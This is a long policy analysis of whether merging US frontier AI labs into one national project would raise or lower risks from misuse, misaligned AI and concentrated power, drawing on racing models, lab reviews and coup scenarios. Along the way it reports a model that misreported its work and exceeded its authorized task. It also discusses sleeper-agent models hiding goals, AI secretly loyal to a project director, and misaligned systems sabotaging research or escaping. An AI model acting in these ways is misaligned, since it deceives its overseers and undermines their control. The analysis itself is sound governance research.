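The case that one project would become dominant depends on AI progress speeding up so much that a lead of several months becomes overwhelming. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might then become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

The argument depends on the project being able to make its AI do what it intends. The obvious candidate to choose the AI's goals is the project's governing board, which would also control any systems the AI built. If AGI improved itself quickly into superintelligence, the board would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Forethought suggests that the project might automate over 99% of the economy, build its own army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The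 board would then decide what happened to the world, including whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing the weights.

How likely this is depends on how fast the speed-up goes, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Forethought says that nobody knows how these will turn out. The note also lists less dramatic outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

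If AI takes over AI research, it might improve its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that some software improvements work well only at a large scale, so they show up as progress only because labs also keep adding compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small and asks companies to publish data that would settle it. According to a footnote in Forethought's proposal for an international project, its author now thinks it more likely than in the original draft that the explosion will be fairly muted.

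Forethought thinks a private company is the type of project least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government has far more force and could step in. No higher authority could do the same to a government's project. Other countries would be the main check, and they have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and could refuse to supply them. Other countries could also bar their citizens from working in the United States, build a rival project, as Europe did with Airbus, or threaten cyberattacks or even war.

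An alliance would include many of the countries that could resist a purely American project, so it would be harder to stop and more likely to become a world government. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. It wants the arrangements to be temporary, so that members must renegotiate them after some years. It also wants voting shares that don't change with population, because a country that could create digital citizens could otherwise multiply its votes.

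Forethought proposes offering countries outside the coalition a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for monopoly would be futile because rivals would attack, or at least threaten to. From Beijing's point of view, an American race to superintelligence is dangerous because the Americans could lose control of their AI, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to China. So China has reason to disable the project before it finishes, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

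They describe sabotage that escalates in steps. States would begin by spying on developers' phones and office messages. They could then covertly spoil training runs by bribing or blackmailing insiders or by making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally a wider war. Defence is hard because data centres above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take three to five times as long as normal construction. Covert sabotage is also hard to detect because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons.

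Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project. They imagine the government sending chips to a desert compound that satellites could easily see and staffing it with top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The Commission did not propose such a compound, so the criticism better fits the secure site that Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed.

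Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals can't observe AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Unlike a missile launch, a software breakthrough may show no outward sign, so a state could strike too late or strike a project that posed no threat. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the threat of a strike could work only if states agreed on clearer and earlier red lines, set before AI was improving itself.

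Sabotage also tends to delay projects without ending them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. If a missile destroyed a data centre, the researchers and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive.

The historical evidence that great powers strike first is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iraq, Syria and Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons. The United States could, so a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre is unlikely unless Beijing believed it was about to lose everything.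 Spying and covert sabotage are much more likely, and they would slow the project down.

A merger could make such sabotage worse, because one well-placed insider could reach the best people and models without having to get into five separate labs. The project's purpose would also be ambiguous. Americans might support it because terrorists had killed thousands of people, while Chinese officials would see their main rival putting its best labs and most of their chips under one command. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections could help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, perhaps using AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to its declared limits. A government that wanted only to keep dangerous models away from terrorists could accept such inspections, but one that also hoped to beat China would have strong reasons to refuse them.

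## How a single project would change the risk from misaligned AI

The last step of the argument is that a merged project, once it exists, would be a greater threat to people than terrorists with chatbots. One risk is that the project might build a misaligned system and be unable to stop it. A private lab could do the same, so the effect of a merger depends on whether one state project would be less likely to do so than five companies would be. Supporters of merging think that labs in a race neglect safety, and that more labs mean more chances of a disastrous mistake. Opponents think a secret project without competitors would be worse at noticing its own mistakes.

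### How a race wears away caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple mathematical model of the risk from racing. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

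A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model is easiest to solve if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

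s = µ / (en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks when µ = 1, the value at which dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

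| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every case compared. The risk rises when teams know their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to be less cautious. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

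Fewer teams are usually safer, but there is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ = 6 (the importance of skill) and e = 0.5 (the enmity between teams), the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and colleagues thought such cases were very specific, and suggested encouraging groups to merge.

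The paper doesn't analyze a race with one entrant, but its assumptions imply the result. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing by cutting corners, chooses complete safety and never causes a disaster. That is far too optimistic, because the model assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe, and nobody yet knows how to do that for an AI more capable than people.

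A merged American project would also still have a rival in China. In the simplest version of the model, the risk for a given µ depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n). If five American labs and one Chinese lab are racing, and the enmity between all of them is 0.3, the product is 1.8 and the risk is 44%. If the American labs merge, n falls from six to two, but if enmity between the two remaining teams rises to 0.9, the product is again 1.8 and the risk is still 44%. The American labs probably have fairly low enmity towards one another, since employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. Two national projects, each under military pressure, might well have much more.

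### What the labs did under pressure in 2026

Competing labs have lately shown more restraint than the model would predict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described stronger monitoring and security for the company's research. OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach its own "Critical" threshold for hacking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, to improve safety.

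OpenAI then went further by pausing training of its most advanced models in September and, a week later, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems team, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it reported what it had done.

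Competition can still be harmful. Both companies slowed down after a run of embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI had a replacement on sale by mid-November. Competition has also shaped the labs' written rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project, she argues, could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about domestic competitors. That is probably the best safety argument for merging. A regulator could also set one threshold for all the labs, though it would have to detect violations from outside.

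### One draw from the urn or five

Another argument for a merger would hold even if nobody were racing. Hadshar and Davidson's comparison of one project with several drew a reply from a critic who borrowed Bostrom's urn. In this version, each ball is an AGI that some project builds. Some are aligned and some are misaligned, and a single misaligned one could be catastrophic, so the fewer draws the better. If each project independently has a chance p of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of n projects does so is:

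1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5% for each project, one project gives a 5% risk and five give about 23%. This is the same formula as for users who might attempt mass murder, but here n is the number of developers, which a merger does reduce.

Five independent draws are an extreme case, however. The leading labs train similar kinds of model on similar data and hire one another's researchers, so a flaw that one of them misses may be present in all five. To allow for this, suppose that with probability ρ the projects all succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The risk from n projects is then:

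ρp + (1 − ρ) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

| Correlation between projects (ρ) | Risk from five projects | Extra risk compared with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 17.6 points |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 8.8 points |
| 0.8 | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 5% | None |

The middle column also shows the break-even point for a merger. At ρ = 0.8, a merged project is safer than five separate labs only if its own chance of disaster is below 8.5%. If secrecy or haste doubled that chance from 5% to 10%, the five labs would be safer. If the labs' risks were independent, the merged project could be four times as dangerous as each lab and still be safer than the five together.

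Nobody has measured ρ, and the evidence is mixed. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) described patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, as one would expect if the labs' methods have common flaws. But GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, although the same company trained both, presumably with much the same methods. Small changes in training seem to matter, so ρ is probably well below 1.

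Merging the American labs would not stop labs elsewhere from building AGI. If four Chinese labs were also building it, merging five American labs into one would cut the number of projects from nine to five. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous system, the risk that at least one would do so would fall from 37% to 23%. A single project can also train more than one system. If it trained five in succession, each with an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, it would face the same 23% risk as five labs that trained one each.

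The urn argument also assumes that attackers have the advantage over defenders. The critic thought that people are so easy to kill or extort that one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent, even if the aligned ones came first. If defenders had the advantage, other labs' systems might contain a serious incident caused by one lab's misaligned system. If the country had only one project, there would be no comparable domestic system to oppose a misaligned one.

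A defender of having several projects replied that one good lab might save the rest, either by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models deceive their makers, which would push every other lab to do more. By the same arithmetic, having more labs would then be better. If each of five labs had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one would solve it is 92%. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors, and expected the evidence to be unclear. The defender thought one good lab would do more good than one bad lab did harm, but accepted that this might change once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilization.

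### Who would catch a single project's mistakes

A merged project would have one safety culture, and the US government's record with programmes run by a single organisation ranges from excellent to dreadful. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a meltdown, largely because Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, was obsessive about training and inspection. NASA had sole charge of the space shuttle. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned against launching Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and seven astronauts died in the launch. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven more, investigators found that NASA's culture still had many of the same faults.

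Competing labs have different safety cultures, and a researcher who thinks one lab is reckless can move to another. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly for that reason. In a merged project, researchers who disagreed with the leadership would have to persuade it, keep quiet or leave the field.

Outsiders have also been able to check the labs' work, though only on the labs' terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, the company thought its other safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on the models not having such misalignment.

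METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, examined that claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in a fuller internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

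Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Reviewers had much better access to the company's private data for a second review in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could again remove non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so.

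Outside investigators can also tell the public things that a company leaves out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published its own technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood produced a separate one. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and contained little about the company's decisions or safety culture, while the outside report was much more alarming. This is only one commentator's reading, but both reports covered the same incident.

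All of this would be harder with a single secret project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a single project would leave no other developers to compare it with. Private companies have some reason to let reviewers in, because customers, investors and future employees want reassurance. A state project that kept its best model to itself would need to reassure only a few officials and members of Congress.

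Secrecy would also slow research on detecting misalignment. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the labs' alignment tests. She wants the companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can develop better standards. If a single project classified that evidence, only people with security clearances could do this work.

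The government has an advantage over METR because it can compel access. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can examine secret programmes without asking permission. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for holding back its model but thought it very worrying that a private company had made the decision. A state project would give that decision to public officials, but the public might not hear about it. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's failings because the Wall Street Journal reported them and Jain answered questions. If a classified project trained a model with the same faults, its director might shelve it too, or might quietly use it, and few outsiders would ever know which.

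### What a safe single project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a merged project safer, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs. She argues that such a project should keep checking how hard alignment is turning out to be, stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what would happen if it succeeded. She also proposes seven safety features. If officials put the project together in the weeks after an attack, the features would probably fare very differently.

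| Feature | What it involves | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of warning signs | Likely to survive, since leaders want to know |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and teams must argue that a model is safe before each new stage | Officials might keep the power to pause for themselves |
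| Board | Civilian technical experts can legally refuse a training run | Likely to be missing at first, because Congress has to create it |
| Audit and risk estimates | Auditors check that staff follow the rules, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Could arrive within months or take years |
| Crisis planning | Analysts track China's progress and plan for emergencies | Likely to survive, since intelligence agencies already do similar work |
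| Verification | Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty | Easy to postpone |
| Limits on automated research | The board sets limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research | In danger if officials want better models quickly |

The idea of a right to pause comes from other dangerous or complicated workplaces. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it if they see a problem. In the AI project, a worried engineer would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the training run at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, up to the board.

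Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a spy or saboteur could abuse this right. She mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the project's auditors or risk team would have to answer quickly. A government that had just suffered an attack and feared infiltration would probably choose the weaker version. How much less safe this would be depends on whether a dangerous model could do serious harm in the minutes or hours before anyone replied.

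Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board is meant to avoid a weakness of the Manhattan Project. In 1945 the government's Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, consulted four physicists who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer precedent. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. But it can only make recommendations, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board to have the final say on safety. She would require more than a simple majority for decisions that might be irreversible, such as using a new AI model inside the project.

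Congress has often been slow to add such oversight after an emergency. It expanded surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but didn't create a board to watch over privacy and civil liberties until 2004. In 2007 it replaced that board, which sat within the White House, with an independent one, but the Senate didn't confirm the new board's chairman until 2013. Congress has sometimes created auditors sooner. The bank bailout law of October 2008 included a special inspector general, whom the Senate confirmed that December. But Congress didn't create one for reconstruction in Afghanistan until more than six years into the war there.

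The rule that teams must show a model is safe before going further is probably the most vulnerable. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet show conclusively that models much more advanced than today's are safe, so a project that obeyed the rule would have to pause, perhaps for years. She would accept that delay. A president who had merged the labs to protect the country might not, especially if intelligence officers reported that China was catching up.

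For the same reason, she wants the analysts who track China kept separate from the people building the AI, who would have an incentive to exaggerate the threat. The Manhattan Project's leaders overestimated Germany's progress, and she thinks this made them more willing to accept risks, including a very small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

Limits on automated research would come under similar pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made the project's research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A cap on the speed-up would protect their ability to understand what the AI was doing, but it would also slow the work the government created the project to do.

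Some effects of an attack could reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Officials worried about theft would guard the data centres, cut them off from the internet and limit who could copy the model weights, which would also make it harder for a misaligned system to escape. These measures would do much less about a system that stayed where it was and gave its operators subtly bad advice or sabotaged their research.

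An urgent project can also keep its checks. Operation Warp Speed saved time on COVID-19 vaccines largely by paying companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on about two months of follow-up data after the last dose, although the White House objected and the rule made approval before the presidential election very unlikely. The FDA could do this because it was separate from the vaccine makers and had long had the legal power to reject their vaccines. No federal agency has a comparable power over AI models.

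## How a single project would change the risk of concentrated power, and the balance of risks

A merged project could keep its AI under perfect control and still be dangerous, because AI that always obeys would give enormous power to whoever gives it orders.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

So far, nobody has been able to seize a country alone. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got in and voted against martial law within three hours, and some commanders later testified that they had held back from orders to drag them out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection if it surpasses the best human experts at designing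 weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

The most visible danger is that a leader could replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. A head of state could press the armed forces to adopt drones and robots that follow presidential orders even when they are illegal. These machines would not need to make up the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other units from intervening. Loyal AI in the civil service could find opponents, write propaganda and keep the country running through a general strike. The Institute for Law & AI reports that in Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, 20 people using AI now do work that used to take 2,000. Such cuts leave fewer people who could object or call a journalist.

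Human supporters also lose faith in a regime over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime with an AI workforce could avoid this by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies of it.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. A project's director could have AI researchers train the next models to favour the director's interests, and those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including the ones the armed forces use. Researchers have already made "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. The armed forces would test a model before trusting it with weapons, but their testers might miss a hidden loyalty if they were far less skilled than the project.

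A company's executives or a handful of officials could also keep the best new model for themselves and say that security required it. They could then have millions of copies work on weapons, hacking and political strategy, including looking for loopholes in the constitution.

*AI-Enabled Coups* combines these dangers in an invented story. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into Project Prometheus, directed by Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. Afraid that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, he has the AI hide a loyalty to him in every later model. No outside body is advanced enough to detect it, and the armed forces install the models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. The president is the victim in this story, so putting an elected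 official formally in charge of the project doesn't settle who controls it.

A merger would weaken the obstacles to each kind of coup.

| Danger | What stands in the way with several labs | What a merger would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | The armed forces can buy from several suppliers, and a lab can refuse a demand, as Anthropic did | The only supplier would already work for the government |
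| Hidden loyalties | Competitors have the skill to find one and a reason to expose it | Few people outside the project could find one |
| Exclusive access | Labs have to sell good models to keep their customers | Nothing would force the project to share its best model |

There are exceptions. Hadshar and Davidson note that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip checks that might reveal a hidden loyalty. They also say merging could spread power more widely if the American labs were about to pull so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, because a clumsy merger might slow them enough for China to remain a counterweight. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on too many conditions.

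### Whether an elected government is a safer owner

Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks private chief executives are the greater danger, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders are a better safeguard than any company's board. He argues that Americans do not protect themselves from a military coup by letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently. He also says the labs barely vet their staff, so even an obscure employee might misuse a model without anyone noticing.

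His worry about executives is reasonable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models they haven't released, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. Companies may also acquire spying and hacking abilities that only states used to have, without answering to voters.

A company executive who tried to use AI to seize power would face the armed forces and several competitors with nearly equal models, whereas a president or the director of a single state project would start with the state's resources and no domestic competitor.

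The nuclear comparison also leaves out what makes AI useful to a dictator. A president can't use a missile to arrest a judge, read everyone's email or staff the tax office, but might be able to use AI for all three. The checks that Aschenbrenner relies on have lasted for centuries, but they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. An officer's refusal to follow an illegal order is effective only while the army still needs officers, and a court needs someone to enforce its rulings. The constitution would therefore protect much better against abuse of power in the project's first year than after AI had taken over most of the government's work.

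Those checks are already under some strain. The Social Cyber Institute judges that American courts are "under pressure but functioning", and notes that the country has fallen to 64th in press freedom, its lowest rank ever. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* argues that federal purchasing has become the country's main way of regulating advanced AI, and that accountability is already weakened if a company can lose government contracts for keeping civilian safeguards, as Anthropic did. In a merged project, no company could insist on a ban like Anthropic's on mass surveillance of Americans.

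Aschenbrenner is probably right that nobody should leave superintelligence to a few unsupervised executives. But separate labs that the government can stop, and that are independent enough to refuse a president, would protect against abuse of power by either side better than unregulated competition or a single state project would.

### What an attack would add

An attack would make people more willing to trust one leader with the project. Within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's approval rating reached 90%, the highest Gallup had ever recorded. Few members of Congress want to argue with a president that popular about who should audit a new agency. Any powers that Congress granted soon after an attack would also tend to outlast the fear, as the ratchet effect predicts.

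The risk of concentrated power also depends on the project's purpose. If the government merged the labs to beat China, the project would mostly focus on Chinese labs and weapons. If it merged them after an American group used a chatbot to carry out an attack, it would want to know which other Americans were planning one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the same surveillance that helps an authoritarian state find dissenters could also find bioterrorists, and even people plotting a coup. So in preventing attacks, the project would be building the tools a future dictator would need.

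A project created to prevent attacks would have less reason to rush than one created to win a race. Officials could slow it down without seeming to abandon its purpose, at least until they received reports that China was catching up.

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht (2026) expects national security officials to gain control over AI one scare at a time, without anyone planning it. After each scare they would overreach, then give up only part of their new control when there was an outcry. Leicht thinks this control could last because AI depends on chips, data centres and huge investments, all of which a government can reach. By contrast, the printing press spread because no ruler of the time was powerful enough to stop it. A modern government could also use its own advanced AI to watch for anyone else building it.

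Leicht thinks the security case is too strong to defeat, so he wants to spread the resulting powers among several bodies. Within the executive branch, he would keep civilian agencies involved alongside the intelligence agencies. The June order has the National Security Agency define which models the order covers, and Leicht fears that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they know enough to make decisions. He would also protect whistleblowers and have some body investigate AI accidents. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, because it can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone.

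He also wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act proposed by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, even if waiting would produce a better one. Congress wrote the PATRIOT Act during an emergency, and it expanded executive power. Finally, he wants independent organizations that test models to grow quickly. If they become better at testing than the National Security Agency, officials will find it harder to claim that only the government has the expertise.

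Leicht admits that none of this would stop a government determined to take control. He is counting on reluctant officials who take the job because somebody must. After thousands of deaths, fewer officials might be reluctant. A secret project could also shut out the independent testers.

His point about timing is stronger. The FDA had its powers before 2020, but an AI safety agency that Congress set up after an attack would have to win its powers from a project that already had the president's support.

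### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson, who also wrote about coups, asked more broadly whether one Western project would be better than several. They considered racing, concentration of power, and security against theft.

A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, which the "Racing to the Precipice" model suggests is dangerous. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulators could slow a race between separate labs. Competition also has benefits, since labs look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals.

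A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead would give the United States more time to slow down just before AI overtook people, so speeding up early could mean less racing later. A merger might increase the lead by pooling chips, but it might also provoke China to merge its own labs or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might refuse to pause even with a comfortable lead.

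Whether a single project would be more secure depends partly on who is trying to steal the models. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but spies would attack it earlier and harder. It might also employ more people. If three labs with 100 employees each merged into a national project that grew to 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to make theft harder but also to make China try harder. So merging would probably do more to keep models from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which makes it a slightly better response to misuse than to the race.

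The risk of concentrated power is the main reason they lean against a merger. Besides making a coup easier, a single project would have less reason to sell good models cheaply, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House, since several projects would have to share the president's attention. Congress could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. But a powerful project could get such rules changed or ignore them, whereas competition restrains companies whether or not they approve.

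They think a merger is "probably net bad", though they are very unsure and think anyone confident that it would be good is mistaken. They say they could be wrong if Washington can't secure several labs at once, if regulation fails to slow the race between American companies, if China lacks the chips to respond to a merger, or if the risk of AI taking over or of world-ending weapons spreading is high enough to outweigh everything else. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

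One critic objected that a thief needs to rob only the least secure lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, or a 33% chance against each of three separate labs because the thief's effort is divided. The chance that at least one of the three loses its model is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To match the single project, each lab would have to cut the thief's chance to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson replied that it matters whether every lab is secure enough, not which arrangement is most secure. They expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects against leading state hackers.

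Another critic thought Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depended on their low estimate of the risk of AI takeover. The critic argued that if misaligned AI is likely to take control, it matters less which people hold power beforehand. They answered that a merger could also make a takeover more likely by intensifying the race with China, and that some dictatorships might be worse than extinction.

A third criticism was that merging would greatly slow AI progress, which is an advantage for anyone who wants more time to make AI safe. The critic compared merging to the history of nuclear fusion, where many designs competed in the 1960s until supporters of one large, expensive type of reactor won most of the funding for decades. Other commenters blamed fusion's slow progress on inadequate magnets and computers. Hadshar and Davidson accepted that a slowdown might help, but didn't want to rely on bureaucracy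 for it, since bureaucracy slows safety work too.

By 2025 Davidson had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. On that view, a drop from five American labs to two or three might be an improvement, but a final merger into one would be worth preventing.

### Adding up the three risks

The invented figures below illustrate what the disagreement depends on. They give the chances, over the next twenty years, of a misuse catastrophe, a catastrophe from misaligned AI and a permanent seizure of power.

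| Arrangement | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs under today's rules | 4% | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Separate labs under strict regulation | 2.5% | 8.5% | 4% | 15% |
| One project, merged in a hurry | 2% | 7% | 9% | 18% |

Here the merger halves the risk of misuse and cuts the risk of misalignment by nearly a third, but it is slightly worse than leaving the labs as they are. It pays only if it removes more risk than it adds. If U, A and P stand for misuse, misalignment and power concentration, with 0 for separate labs and 1 for the merged project, the condition is:

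(U₀ − U₁) + (A₀ − A₁) > P₁ − P₀

The left side is 2 + 3 = 5 points and the right side is 6. The merger would break even if it raised the risk of concentrated power to 8% instead of 9%.

Whether a merger lowers total risk depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is to begin with. Suppose a merger always removes 30% of that danger. If the risk from misaligned AI starts at 20%, the merger removes six points of it, and the total risk falls from 27% to 25%. If it starts below about 13%, the merger raises the total. Two people could therefore agree about what a merger does and still disagree about whether to have one, because one of them thinks AI takeover is much more likely.

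A massacre would also make people think another one more likely. Suppose the estimated misuse risk with separate labs rises from 4% to 12%. If a merger halved that risk, the total would fall from 25% to 22%, and merging would be the better choice. If a merger removed only a quarter of it, the total would be 25% either way. Even a quarter may be too high, because a merger does little to prevent misuse through open weights and ordinary accounts.

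Comparing a merger with today's rules makes the merger look better than it should, because a government able to merge the labs after an attack could probably also regulate them strictly. In this example, strict regulation (the second row) is safer than either a merger or today's rules.

Adding the chances is a simplification, partly because the disasters can overlap. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 16.2% for separate labs under today's rules and 17.1% for the hurried merger, so correcting for overlap in this way makes little difference.

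How bad each disaster would be matters much more. An attack that killed 20,000 people would be terrible, but the country would recover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could let a regime, or a world government with no competitors, last for an extremely long time. Treating the two disasters as equally bad gives misuse too much weight, which favours the merger. If a misuse catastrophe counts for a tenth as much as the others, merging the labs raises the total from 13.4 to 16.2.

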